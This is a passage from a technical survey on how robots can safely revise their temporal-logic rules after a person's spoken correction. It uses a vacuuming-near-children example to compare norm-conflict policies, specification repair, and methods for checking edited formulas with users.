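The penalty values here are invented, and the probabilities would be hard to get, since a parser's scores don't measure what a parent wants. The calculation also covers only one afternoon. The parent answers the question once, but the rule applies every time a child walks past, so a wrong guess can cause trouble every day. It can therefore be worth asking about a lasting rule when it wouldn't be worth asking about a single action.

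## Fitting a new rule to the rules and tasks already in force

Once the system knows what the parent meant, the new rule has to work alongside the robot's existing rules and tasks. Bans on a robot's own actions can't contradict each other, because a robot that does nothing obeys them all. But a ban can conflict with a duty or a permission. "Never vacuum near children" conflicts with "vacuum the living room today" if the children spend the whole day there. It also conflicts with "you may if an adult is there", but a program that looks for contradictions between formulas will miss this conflict, because LTL has no formula for a permission. The system has to decide which statement takes priority before it writes the rule.

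### The newest norm first

Kasenberg and colleagues give each of their shopping robot's rules a weight and a priority. Rules with the same priority can trade off against each other. If the vacuuming ban has a weight of 10 and each household chore has a weight of 1, the robot would leave one room dirty rather than vacuum beside a child, but eleven chores together would outweigh the ban. Rules with different priorities never trade off, so no number of chores could justify breaking a ban that ranks above them.

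When a user adds a norm in conversation, the system ranks it above all the older ones. This suits corrections, since a parent who objects to something usually wants the objection to take effect. But people also give orders without thinking about the rules already in force. If the parent bans vacuuming near children on Monday and says "you must vacuum the living room" on Tuesday, the duty outranks the ban. If the children stay in the room all day, the robot will vacuum near them. Similarly, if a user repeated the order that the shopping robot must leave the store with everything, that order would outrank the rule against theft. If the robot could pay for only one of two items, it would steal the other.

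Kasenberg and colleagues suggest a remedy but have not built it. The robot could work out what it would do with the new norm at several priorities and ask the user which behaviour is best. The parent would then choose between "I would vacuum at three o'clock with Mia in the room" and "I would leave the living room dirty today".

### Exceptions, cancellations and overlaps

In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, how the dialogue agent SocialBot resolves a conflict between a permission and a ban depends on what each covers and when the person stated it. A later permission that falls within a ban adds an exception to it, and a later ban that covers a whole permission cancels it. If the ban covers only part of what the permission allows, or the two partly overlap, the ban applies wherever they conflict, regardless of which came first.

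Applied to the vacuuming robot, the two policies have these results:

| What the parent says, in order | Shopping robot's policy | SocialBot's policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Never vacuum near children." "You may vacuum near children if an adult is there." | The ban stays, because no stored norm matches the permission exactly | The robot may vacuum near children when an adult is there |
| The same two sentences in reverse | The ban applies in full | The ban applies in full |
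| "Never vacuum near children." "You must vacuum the living room." | The robot vacuums beside a child if it can't finish otherwise | The robot doesn't vacuum near children |
| The same two sentences in reverse | The robot leaves the room dirty if the children stay | The robot doesn't vacuum near children |

SocialBot's policy is safer in the third row, but partly because it treats "must" as "may". A household robot needs some duties it has to carry out. Ranking those duties below safety bans, regardless of which was stated first, would avoid the dangerous result and still keep the duty.

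SocialBot's result can also depend on how the parser divides a sentence. The system stores a norm's behaviour separately from its context and compares only the behaviours to decide which norm is narrower. Suppose the parent bans vacuuming near children and later says "you may vacuum", meaning that the baby has woken up. If the parser stores "vacuuming near children" as the banned behaviour, the ban is narrower than the permission and stays in force. If it stores "vacuuming" as the behaviour and "children are near" as the context, both norms concern the same behaviour, so the later permission overrides the ban and the robot may vacuum beside an unattended child.

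### Writing the exceptions in LTL

SocialBot's norms are written in predicate calculus, a logic of objects and their relations, rather than in temporal logic. The paper's opening example shows what translating them would involve. Karli tells an agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says it may tell her husband which prescriptions she takes. When she has children, she says it must share her health conditions with them.

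Assume that the agent shares at most one item with one person at each step. Let s mean that it is sharing one of Karli's records, p that the item is a prescription, h that the recipient is her husband, q that the item is a health condition, and k that the recipient is one of her children. The rule then changes as follows:

| Statement | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|
| The ban | G¬s |
| The permission about her husband | G(s → (p∧h)) |
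| The instruction about her children | G(s → ((p∧h) ∨ (q∧k))) |

Each exception weakens the rule by adding an alternative on the right of the arrow. If Karli repeated her original ban, the rule would go back to G¬s. The last statement should also add a duty such as F(s∧q∧k), because "must" means more than permission.

SocialBot avoids this rewriting by working directly from the stored statements. A planner that needs formulas can't do that, but a program could also store the statements and generate a new formula from them after each correction. The original ban would then still be available if Karli withdrew an exception.

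The researchers proved that their rules never make the same behaviour both permissible and impermissible in the same context. SocialBot made no mistakes on 1,536 synthetic dialogues covering every type of conflict, but the dialogues involved only one action, and all the norms in a conflict came from the same person. The method also needs background knowledge to detect that one norm falls within another. For example, SocialBot needs the fact that a prescription is a medical record, and a vacuuming robot would need the fact that a toddler is a child.

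### What silence means

No set of statements covers everything, so a system also needs a default for behaviour that nobody has mentioned. The SocialBot paper recommends forbidding sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, until somebody permits them, and allowing ordinary acts, such as walking or sitting, until somebody forbids them. SocialBot handles private information, so it forbids acts by default.

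An LTL rule set is permissive by default, because it allows every trace that no formula excludes. To make the default cautious for a particular action, a designer has to start with a ban. For example, a home robot might start with no rule about vacuuming but with the rule G¬m, where m means that the robot is opening the medicine cabinet. The correction "You may open it when I ask" would then add an exception to a ban that nobody in the house had stated.

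An earlier system for learning norms from language, described in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022), doesn't take the order of statements into account. It treats each statement as evidence and combines the evidence with Dempster–Shafer theory, which can leave some belief uncommitted. Suppose "never vacuum near children" gives a weight of 0.9 to "impermissible" and "you may vacuum near children" gives 0.9 to "optional", with 0.1 uncommitted each time. In either order, the combined weights are about 0.47 for each answer and 0.05 uncommitted. This makes sense for learning what a community thinks from many speakers, but it doesn't suit a parent who has changed their mind, because the old statement counts as much as the new one.

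### When a ban makes a task impossible

A ban can also conflict with a task because of what other people do. Suppose the robot has the task Fv (vacuum at some point) and the parent adds G¬(v∧c) (never vacuum while the children are in). The robot can obey both only if the children are out at some point. Some traces meet this condition, so the formulas are satisfiable together and a check for contradictions, such as LTLGuard's, would find nothing wrong.

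But the robot controls only v. A rule set is realizable if the robot has a strategy that satisfies it whatever its surroundings do within the stated assumptions. If those assumptions allow a child to stay in the room forever, no strategy works, because the robot must either break the ban or put off the task forever. Behaviour by the surroundings that defeats every strategy, such as a child being near at every step, is called a counter-strategy.

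An assumption can make the rule set realizable. On a trace that never ends, GF¬c means that the child is away again and again. The robot can then wait until no child is near and vacuum at that step, so it has a strategy for

GF¬c → (Fv ∧ G¬(v∧c)).

Checking whether a set of LTL rules is realizable can take doubly exponential time in general. Many systems therefore use a fragment of LTL called GR(1), which allows polynomial-time methods. A GR(1) specification consists of assumptions about the surroundings and guarantees about the robot's behavior. Each states how things start, what can happen from one step to the next, or what must happen again and again. The task Fv would become GFv, which requires the robot to keep returning to the vacuuming.

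The effect of a false assumption depends on its type. Under the strict definition that Georgescu and colleagues use, the robot may drop only its recurring duties when an assumption about recurring events is false. If the child never leaves, the assumption GF¬c is false, so the robot may leave the floor dirty, but it must still obey the ban.

A broken assumption about individual steps is more dangerous. Suppose the designer assumed that no child is ever home during school hours, and one day a child stays home sick. From then on, the definition doesn't require the robot to keep any of its guarantees, so the robot may vacuum beside the sick child without violating its specification. A ban meant to hold unconditionally should therefore not depend on such assumptions.

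### Asking the person for the missing assumption

Most people wouldn't think of telling a robot that children leave the room from time to time. Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction*, describe a robot that finds the missing assumption and asks about it. It works as follows:

1. The robot translates the user's instruction into LTL and tries to synthesize a controller, a program that chooses its actions so as to satisfy the formulas.
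2. If the specification is unrealizable, the robot adds what it can currently see, such as an open bin, and tries again.
3. If that fails, it extracts a counter-strategy and looks for an assumption that would rule it out. The assumption always has the form GF(…), with one or more sensor conditions inside the brackets.
4. It turns the assumption into a yes-or-no question, using the user's own words for the object.
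5. If the user says "yes", it adds the assumption and tries again. It continues until it has a controller or the user has rejected every suggestion.

For the vacuuming robot, the counter-strategy keeps a child near at every step, which leads to the assumption GF¬c. The robot could ask, "Will the children leave the living room from time to time?" If the parent says "yes", the robot keeps both the task and the ban.

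The wording of a question has to match the formula behind it. For a sorting task, Boteanu and colleagues' robot asks, "Will the blue block remain within reach?", but the formula assumes only that the robot will see a blue block again and again. A user who plans to borrow the block for a minute would have to answer "no", although the assumption is true. Similarly, a parent would answer "no" to "Will the children stay out of the living room?" even if the formula requires only occasional absences. The robot also combines two conditions in one question, whether the red cube will stay within reach and whether the user will remove the block on top of it, which a person might want to answer separately.

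To test the translation step, the researchers showed people videos of a simulated robot sorting or stacking coloured cubes and asked them to type instructions that would produce the behaviour. They selected 39 sorting and 21 stacking instructions. A model trained on all 60 recovered the full meaning of 42 (70%). Separate models for each task recovered 28 of the 39 sorting instructions and 19 of the 21 stacking instructions. The researchers tested each model on the instructions it was trained on, so accuracy on new ones would probably be lower. They also ran the dialogue on a real two-armed robot, but didn't measure how well people understood the questions or whether they answered correctly.

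The loop is for specifications that fail only in some environments. If the rules contradict each other in every environment, no assumption about the environment can help, and the robot has to tell the user which instructions conflict. Lignos and colleagues' generation tree allows it to do this.

### Changing the task when no assumption helps

If the parent answers that the children will be in the living room all day, a rule or the task has to change. One approach is to find the smallest change that makes the task possible. *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2014) considers a robot that must visit several areas and return to its starting point without crossing one of them again. If the robot moves fast, it needs wider safety margins, and the enlarged forbidden area can block the way back. The user sees an open route on the map and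 doesn't know why the task failed.

Kim and colleagues' method works on the specification's automaton, where each transition between states has conditions. It deletes as few of these conditions as it can to give the robot a path to success. Finding the smallest set of deletions is NP-complete, so exact methods are practical only for small problems. They also give a faster approximate method that usually found the optimum in their experiments, although in general there is no fixed limit on how far its answer can be from the optimum.

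Choosing the revision that deletes the fewest conditions can lead to a terrible choice, as the vacuuming example shows. The formula Fv ∧ G¬(v∧c) requires the robot to vacuum at some point, but never near a child. Its automaton moves from "not yet vacuumed" to "vacuumed" when v∧¬c is true. If a child is always near, deleting ¬c from that transition makes the formula satisfiable, and the robot may then vacuum once beside the child. Giving up the task requires deleting both v and ¬c, so the smallest revision removes the child's protection and keeps the chore.

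People can avoid this by ranking the acceptable changes themselves. In *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction*, Kamale, Yu and Vasile (2025) describe a robot that has to fetch bread and ice cream from a supermarket. If it can't, the user would accept bread from a bakery at a penalty of 5, ice cream from a nearby shop at a penalty of 7, or no ice cream at a penalty of 12. A parent could similarly let the vacuuming robot clean the hallway instead, wait until bedtime, or skip the job. Vacuuming beside a child wouldn't be on the list, so the planner couldn't choose it.

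Penalties need to be chosen carefully because the planner minimises the distance travelled plus the penalties. Kamale and colleagues intend it to relax a task only when the full version is impossible, but it could accept a penalty of 5 to avoid a long trip to the supermarket. Their fast search method can also miss the user's first choice. In one of two small examples, it cut computing time by 92% but picked a substitute with a higher penalty than necessary. For the hardest task on a map of New York City's roads, it took about 4.5 minutes instead of 49, but its plan was 21% worse than the best one.

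Sometimes an old assumption turns out to be false. Georgescu and colleagues start from a trace that breaks an assumption and look for a weaker assumption that fits the trace. They weaken the robot's guarantees only if they have to, and when two solutions have equivalent assumptions, they prefer the one with the stronger guarantees. For example, after the child stays home sick, the robot could replace "no child is home during school hours" with GF¬c. It could keep both the ban and its duty to vacuum, but would have to wait for the room to empty. In all five of their case studies, including the bus arbiter, the researchers found a solution that kept every original guarantee.

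### Rules that arrive in the middle of a job

A correction usually arrives while the robot is working, just after it has done something wrong. Suppose the robot has to clean the bedroom and then the living room. It has finished the bedroom when the parent bans vacuuming near children. The robot would have to clean the bedroom again if it counted progress on the old task only from this moment. If it applied the ban from the start of the job, the ban would already be broken, and no later behaviour could satisfy it.

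De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, judge each goal from the moment it arrives. Their method has four steps:

1. It builds an automaton for the new goal.
2. It takes the automaton for the old goal and moves it forward through everything that has happened so far.
3. It combines the two automata into a game between the agent and its surroundings.
4. It looks for a winning strategy in that game. If there is none, the goals conflict.

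The shopping robot's way of counting violations would work badly in the same situation. A plain ban such as G¬(v∧c) counts as broken at most once per run, however often the robot breaks it. If the planner counted the violation that led to the correction, a second one that afternoon would not raise the count, so the ban would no longer affect the robot's plan.

De Giacomo and colleagues compared two versions of their method. One stores the automata of earlier goals, and the other rewrites the earlier goals as new formulas and rebuilds their automata. In a simulated task about keeping one plant alive, the first version added all 30 goals within an hour, taking 9 seconds on average. The second added 19 and took 155 seconds on average. With ten plants, the first version added 15 goals and the second added 10. Nine seconds is too long when a robot is about to hit a child, but most of these goals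 were far more complicated than a household ban. Gundana and Kress-Gazit's robot added a simple new ban in a fraction of a second.

The method detects conflicts but doesn't resolve them. De Giacomo and colleagues leave the choice between rejecting the new goal and dropping an old one to future work. The goals also expire when the job ends, so a robot would have to add the parent's ban again before the next job.

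Their setup also differs from GR(1) in who moves first at each step. In GR(1), the robot sees whether a child is near before it decides whether to vacuum. In their setup, the robot acts first, so a child could run in just as it switches on. No strategy can therefore guarantee both Fv and G¬(v∧c), even if the child leaves again and again. The robot can obey G(c → X¬v), which gives it one step to switch off. But that rule applies only from the step when it is added, so it would allow one more step of vacuuming beside a child who is already there. The robot should therefore switch off as soon as it hears the objection and work out its new plan afterwards.

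### When the warning comes too late

Some new rules are physically impossible to obey by the time the robot receives them. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a robot that accepts spoken-style instructions such as "Avoid the floor mat and weights". A vision-language model finds the named objects in the camera image and marks their area on the floor as forbidden. A second program calculates every position and heading from which the robot can no longer avoid that area, and a safety controller keeps the robot out of those states. The system doesn't use temporal logic, but a forbidden area means the same as the rule G¬(the robot is in the area).

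In a simulated home gym, the researchers gave the instruction 6, 9 or 12 seconds into the run. The calculation took 3 seconds. When the instruction came at 12 seconds, the robot couldn't avoid the area completely and could only leave it as fast as possible. An ordinary planner without the safety controller, given the same information, already failed when the instruction came at 9 seconds because it couldn't turn quickly enough.

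Vague descriptions could also make the forbidden area too large. When the instruction named the floor mat and weights, the forbidden area was 0.83 times the true size. When it named an "exercise station", the area was about four times too large and covered most of the room. An oversized area could needlessly make the robot's task impossible, and the person couldn't shrink it with further instructions because each instruction can only add to the forbidden area.

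A grace period would help with distance rules. If the robot is 1.4 metres from a child when the parent says "stay two metres away", G(d ≥ 2) is broken from the start. The system could use F[0,5]G(d ≥ 2) instead, which gives the robot five seconds to move back and then requires it to stay back.

### Who may change a norm

So far, every correction has come from a parent, but the shopping robot would also obey a visitor, a child or a burglar who said "you may". Kasenberg and colleagues suggest two safeguards, trusted users and irremovable norms, but their system includes neither.

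If a system ranks the newest norm first, a visitor who can't delete the ban on vacuuming near children could still override it by saying "you must vacuum the living room now", because the new duty would outrank the ban. An irremovable norm therefore also needs a permanent place at the top of the ranking. A false answer to one of the robot's questions could have a similar effect if it added an assumption that the ban depended on.

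A program can protect a norm from indirect edits by checking that every proposed rule set still implies it. This check doesn't depend on the correction's wording, so it would catch a deletion, an overly broad exception, or a mistranslation. It would not catch a change to what the propositions mean, such as a new setting that makes c true only when a child is within ten centimetres.

People also need protection from unwanted new rules. A visitor can disable the robot by telling it "never leave your charger". But the robot should stop when a child shouts "stop!", even if the child has no authority over its rules. One compromise would let anyone impose a temporary ban but let only a parent make it permanent or loosen an existing one. Even a temporary ban can do harm, since "don't make any noise" could prevent the robot from sounding a smoke alarm.

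SocialBot handles authority by keeping each person's norms separate. Plato's norms govern what it may reveal about Plato, and Socrates can't change them. This works well for personal information, which usually has a clear owner, but vacuuming in a shared living room affects everyone in the house. If one parent allows it during a nap and the other forbids it, SocialBot's method can't weigh their wishes against each other.

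Making a norm irremovable also makes any mistake in it permanent. If the designer locked G¬(v∧c), the parent could never add the exception for a supervising adult. If a translator turned the parent's sentence into G¬v and the system locked that, the robot could never vacuum again. A narrower rule is safer to lock. If the locked norm were G((v∧c) → a), the parent could still switch between banning vacuuming near children completely and allowing it under supervision, but nobody could permit the robot to vacuum near an unsupervised child.

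## Checking the changed formula with the person who gave the correction

Before the system adopts an edit, the parent should have a chance to check it. Few parents can read G((v∧c) → a), and even people trained in temporal logic often misread such formulas, so the simplest method, showing the parent the new formula, is unlikely to work.

### How well people understand temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them heard a talk on robot planning. Its introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. Their surveys used short formulas about a panel with red, green and blue lights. A group of 57 students on a logic course got 23% of their answers wrong when translating formulas into English, and 47% when translating English into LTL. For 29 researchers who already knew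 some LTL, the figures were 15% and 28%.

Many of the errors involved U ("until"). About half of the students forgot that its second part must eventually happen, so they would misread ¬v U a as allowing a day when no adult comes.

A later survey suggests that examples are easier to check than formulas. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues questioned 24 people, most of whom were attending a symposium on LTLf. The respondents got 34% of the formulas they wrote and 20% of their descriptions wrong, but only 8% of the questions about whether a trace satisfied a formula. Among 31 students who had not yet had a lecture on LTL, the figures were 66%, 48% and 27%. Part of the difference arises because people can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question.

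Translating the formula into English may not help the person check it much. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with STL rules for one team. In each of 30 cases, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could obey the rules. They got an average of 45% right, when guessing would give 33%. The rules appeared as formulas, decision trees or indented English text. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

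The participants also tended to approve the rules. They were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win, but usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A parent could make the same mistake by approving the new rule after picturing one afternoon on which it works well.

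In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with only two possible answers. Participants were right 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

People without logic training did much better in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), which describes a system for searching an agent's driving behaviour with queries based on LTLf. They could read and write queries, although some ignored the constraints on what the agent did in between. A query describes one kind of behaviour to look for, whereas Siu and colleagues' participants had to consider everything the rules allowed.

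Checking a single household rule is easier than judging a strategy for a game, so these scores don't predict how often parents would approve a wrong rule. Training might help engineers, but parents shouldn't need it to correct a vacuum cleaner. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes one form of training, an automated tutor based on the known misconceptions.

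### Restating the formula for the user

The system in *Feedback Makes Perfect* never shows the user a formula. It works in rounds:

1. A language model translates the user's request into an STL formula.
2. A back-translator restates the formula in ordinary language. It receives only the formula, so it can't copy the user's wording or correct the model's mistakes.
3. The user accepts the restatement or explains what is wrong with it.
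4. If the user objects, the model uses the whole conversation to write a new formula. The process stops after ten rounds if the user still hasn't accepted one.

The researchers compare this loop to an amplifier with negative feedback, which can be accurate even if its main component isn't, as long as the feedback is precise. Restating a formula is easier than writing one, because the formula already contains every condition, threshold and time limit. The loop can also catch mistakes the model makes in translating a clear request. A system such as ClarifySTL can miss these because it asks its questions before the final translation.

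In one example, a user asks for a projector room's blackout blind to "remain closed for the next 5 minutes". The model writes F[0,300](blind closed), and the back-translator restates this as the blind being closed at some point within the next 300 seconds. The user replies that it must stay closed throughout. The model changes F to G, and the user accepts the new restatement.

In another example, the method gets only one of four constraints right. A robot must stay still in a room for 15 minutes from 7:00, pick up food between 7:15 and 7:20, deliver it within two minutes of picking it up, and keep its speed below 2 m/s throughout. The model's first formula requires only that the robot be still at some moment in the first 15 seconds. It uses seconds instead of minutes and F instead of G, and it omits the pickup, the delivery deadline and the speed limit. By round 4, the model corrects the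 rule about staying still. The user keeps asking for the other three constraints, but the model repeats the same formula until round 10 and never adds them.

Both examples used a small model with 3 billion parameters, and it was hard to predict which mistakes it could fix. When the rule required a parking planner to start within 2 seconds of a car reaching the parking zone, the model put the deadline in the wrong place but corrected it by round 3. It made the same mistake with a rule requiring a route-guidance system to respond within 3 seconds, and didn't correct it in ten rounds.

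### Results with an automated judge and with people

The researchers tested seven Qwen language models on 500 requirements for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. An automated judge decided whether to accept each restatement, and a simulated user wrote the corrections. In a separate study, people judged the restatements and wrote the corrections for 40 requirements, each tried with all seven models.

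| Model | First formula correct | Accepted by the automated judge within ten rounds | Accepted by people within ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 3 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 20 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 25 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 40 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 81.4% | 99.0% | 38 of 40 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 37 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 39 of 40 |

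The middle column, which the paper calls "closed-loop accuracy", counts every formula that the judge accepted, including wrong ones. The judge consisted of three language models that compared the request with the restatement and took a majority vote. It agreed with experts in 398 of 400 test cases, and experts who reviewed 634 of the formulas it had accepted found 629 correct. For the strongest models, most of the rise from about 89% to 99% therefore seems to be a real gain in accuracy.

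The content of the corrections mattered. In a separate test, the researchers replaced each correction with a message that the formula was wrong and the model should try again. The share of correct formulas fell from 76% to 50% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 99.5% to about 90% for the strongest one. Both lower figures are only slightly above the models' first-attempt accuracy, so a parent who answers a restatement with "no, that's wrong" would give the model little help.

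The simulated user was patient and precise, and real people may not be. This user accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions (72%), but that rate depends heavily on the mix of models. With the four strongest models, the user accepted a formula in 154 of 160 sessions and wrote an average of 0.6 corrections per session. With the other three, the user accepted a formula in only 48 of 120 sessions. This is a problem for a robot that runs a small model at home to keep conversations private. The 7-billion-parameter model needed an average of 3.7 corrections per session and still failed in 15 of 40.

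Participants in these sessions wrote 730 corrections, which makes this one of the few tests of translation on real corrections. But they were correcting drafts of rules they had just requested, not a robot's behaviour or an older rule.

### Why acceptance doesn't prove a match

*Feedback Makes Perfect* doesn't report how many people took part in the user study or how many of the 202 accepted formulas were correct. The experts' review covered only formulas accepted by the automated judge. The user study therefore shows how often people were satisfied with the restatement, but a formula could be wrong even when they were satisfied.

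Two of the paper's own examples show how this can happen. In one, a car's hazard lights must start flashing within half a second "whenever" the driver presses the switch or the car places an emergency call. As printed, the formula that the judge accepted in round 7 is

(switch → F[0,0.5]flash) ∧ (call → F[0,0.5]flash).

The formula has no outer G, so it applies only at time zero. If the driver presses the switch a minute later, the lights can stay off without breaking the rule.

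In the other example, a drone must reach a band of altitudes within 40 seconds and then stay in it for five minutes. If b means that the drone is in the band, the model's first formula, F[0,40](b ∧ G[0,300]b), was a reasonable translation, but the judge rejected it. In round 8, the judge accepted ¬b U[0,40] (b ∧ G[0,300]b). Under the paper's definition of U, the left side must still be true when the right side becomes true. The drone would have to be outside and inside the band at once, so no flight could satisfy the accepted formula. A satisfiability checker would have found the contradiction.

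Repeated rounds make it more likely that a wrong formula will be accepted. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong formulas. If the model produces a wrong formula in all ten rounds, the judge has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of accepting one. The researchers tested this by adding false acceptances at a rate of 10%. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the system then accepted a formula for 83% of requirements, but only 37% of all its formulas were correct, so more than half of the accepted ones were wrong. With the strongest model, accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 97.4%, because it seldom produced a wrong formula. Tired parents might well approve more than 10% of wrong restatements, given how readily participants in Siu and colleagues' study approved bad rules.

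The restatement itself can also be wrong. In one case, a simulated user asked for a battery to charge faster whenever solar generation was greater than household demand. The model translated the request correctly, but the back-translator kept rendering "greater than" as "not equal to", so the user rejected the correct formula ten times. It would be more dangerous if a faulty restatement made a wrong formula sound right.

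*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a check that could catch such errors. The system translates the restatement into a second formula and tests whether the two formulas are logically equivalent. "Not equal to" would become ≠ instead of >, so the formulas would differ. The system still needs to ask the user, because a wrong formula passes the check if its restatement is faithful. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that passing a roundtrip check is not always a reliable sign that the original translation was correct.

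Comparing only the wording is an even weaker check. *VeriTrans* (2026) scores how similar the restated sentence is to the original, but notes that this doesn't test whether the sentence and the formula mean the same thing. "Vacuum near children if an adult is there" and "vacuum near children only if an adult is there" differ by one word, but only the second forbids vacuuming near children when no adult is there.

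Even an accurate restatement can mislead the parent. If the model writes ¬(v∧c) U a for "you may if an adult is there", the restatement might be "I won't vacuum near a child until an adult is present", which sounds like what the parent asked for. The back-translator should also state the consequence, for example "after that, I may vacuum near children even if the adult leaves".

### What a restatement of one rule leaves out

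A rule can match the parent's intention exactly and still not have the effect the parent wants. Suppose the parent says "you may if an adult is there" while G¬v, the ban left over from when the baby was ill, is still in force. The system correctly adds the exception and restates it as "I won't vacuum near a child unless an adult is present". The parent can't tell from that sentence that G¬v still stops the robot from vacuuming at all.

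Deletions are harder to confirm because they leave no formula for the back-translator to describe. If the system misinterprets the same permission and deletes the ban, the robot could announce which rule it has removed, but the parent would have to work out what the robot is now allowed to do.

A restatement also leaves out how the changed rule affects the robot's tasks. A parent who hears "I will never vacuum near children" may not realize that the living room will stay dirty while the children are home.

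The system could read out the whole rule set, as Kasenberg and colleagues' shopping robot does on request. That works for three rules, but with 20 the parent would have to work out how they combine, which is close to the task that Siu and colleagues' participants found difficult.

### Comparing behaviour before and after an edit

The system could instead tell the parent what the edit changes. Let R be all the old rules joined with "and", and let R′ be all the new ones. Two formulas then describe the effect of the edit:

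- R′ ∧ ¬R describes the newly permitted behaviour.
- R ∧ ¬R′ describes the newly forbidden behaviour.

A program can search for a trace that satisfies each formula. Roy and Huang's learner already searches this way for traces that distinguish two candidate formulas. Here the program would compare the complete rule sets, so it would account for the other rules. If neither formula has a satisfying trace, the edit has no effect.

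For the parent's exception, R is G¬(v∧c) and R′ is G((v∧c) → a). The newly permitted behaviour is G((v∧c) → a) ∧ F(v∧c), meaning the robot vacuums near a child at least once and only does so with an adult present. The shortest example is a single step where v, c and a are all true. The change forbids nothing new, because R implies R′.

The table shows how several edits would change which of the 512 three-step traces the rules allow. The starting rule set contains only G¬(v∧c), except in the last row, where it also contains G¬v.

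| Edit | Newly permitted | Newly forbidden | What the robot could tell the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the ban with the exception | 127 | 0 | "I may now vacuum beside Mia while you're in the room." |
| Delete the ban | 296 | 0 | "I may now vacuum beside Mia, even when she is alone." |
| Replace the ban with ¬(v∧c) U a | 199 | 27 | "Once you've looked in, I may vacuum beside Mia after you leave." |
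| Add the exception but keep the ban | 0 | 0 | "Nothing has changed. I still can't vacuum near children." |
| Replace the ban with the exception while G¬v is in force | 0 | 0 | "Nothing has changed. I still can't vacuum at all." |

A parent who hears these sentences could reject every edit except the one in the top row. The 27 newly forbidden traces in the third row are another sign of a mistake, because a permission shouldn't forbid anything.

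When nothing has changed, the program can look for the cause by leaving out each rule in turn and checking whether the robot could then vacuum near a supervised child. In the last row, the cause is G¬v. The robot could ask, "You banned all vacuuming when the baby was ill. Does that still apply?" If several rules each block the permission on their own, the program would have to leave out more than one at a time.

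### Choosing which examples to show

A single example may not be enough to catch a wrong change. If the system has deleted the ban, the shortest newly permitted trace could be one in which an adult is present. The parent would approve that trace without learning that the robot may also vacuum beside an unattended child.

The G(…) rules in this example have no temporal operator inside the brackets, so the program can avoid this by comparing the combinations of propositions they permit at a single step. The exception newly permits only v∧c∧a, while deleting the ban also permits v∧c∧¬a. The robot can describe each in a sentence. With more propositions, the list would soon be too long unless the program left out those that make no difference, such as whether music is playing.

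Rules about order or deadlines need longer examples. The program should start with the examples most likely to reveal a mistake. The parent mentioned an adult, so the program should look for newly permitted behaviour in which the adult is missing or has left. If it finds none, the robot can truthfully add, "I still won't vacuum beside a child who is alone."

For measured quantities, the useful examples lie close to the limit. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people runs that only just satisfy an STL rule. If an edit changes the minimum distance from 2 metres to 1.5, the robot could describe passing a child at exactly 1.5 metres. This run has a robustness of 0 under the new rule and −0.5 under the old one. Both rules would permit passing at 5 metres, so that example would not help the parent check the edit.

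The wording of the question also matters, because people tend to approve and will often answer "Is this right?" with a quick "yes". Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. For example, the robot could ask, "When you leave the room, should I stop or carry on?" A parent who answers "stop" has also given the translator a specific correction, which is more useful than telling it to try again.

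A new ban can take effect before the parent confirms it, but a permission should wait for confirmation.

### Whether the comparison would help people

This before-and-after comparison is a proposal that no published study appears to have tested on people who correct a robot's rules. It can separate good edits from bad ones in a small example, as the counts in the table show, but a parent might still misunderstand the sentences or stop listening to them.

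The evidence on whether example traces help is mixed. The surveys found that people judge individual traces more accurately than they describe formulas, and Greenman and colleagues recommend that tools show example traces. In the experiment by Hurley and colleagues, however, working with examples made no significant difference. Participants who had to draw paths that obeyed the rules before answering were right 66–67% of the time, compared with 62% for those who didn't draw any.

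Drawing paths is harder than looking at them. When the software didn't check the paths participants drew, 34% of those paths broke the rules they were supposed to illustrate. A program would produce only correct examples and could look for the dangerous ones first. But Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing paths made people focus on a few possibilities and overlook the rest, and ready-made examples could have the same effect.

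An experiment could settle this by giving people a correction, the old rules and an edit that is wrong half the time. One group would read a restatement of the new rule, and another would read what the edit newly permits and forbids. The researchers would count how many wrong edits each group approved and how many correct ones it rejected. The wrong edits should include deletions and leftover bans, since a restatement is least likely to reveal those.
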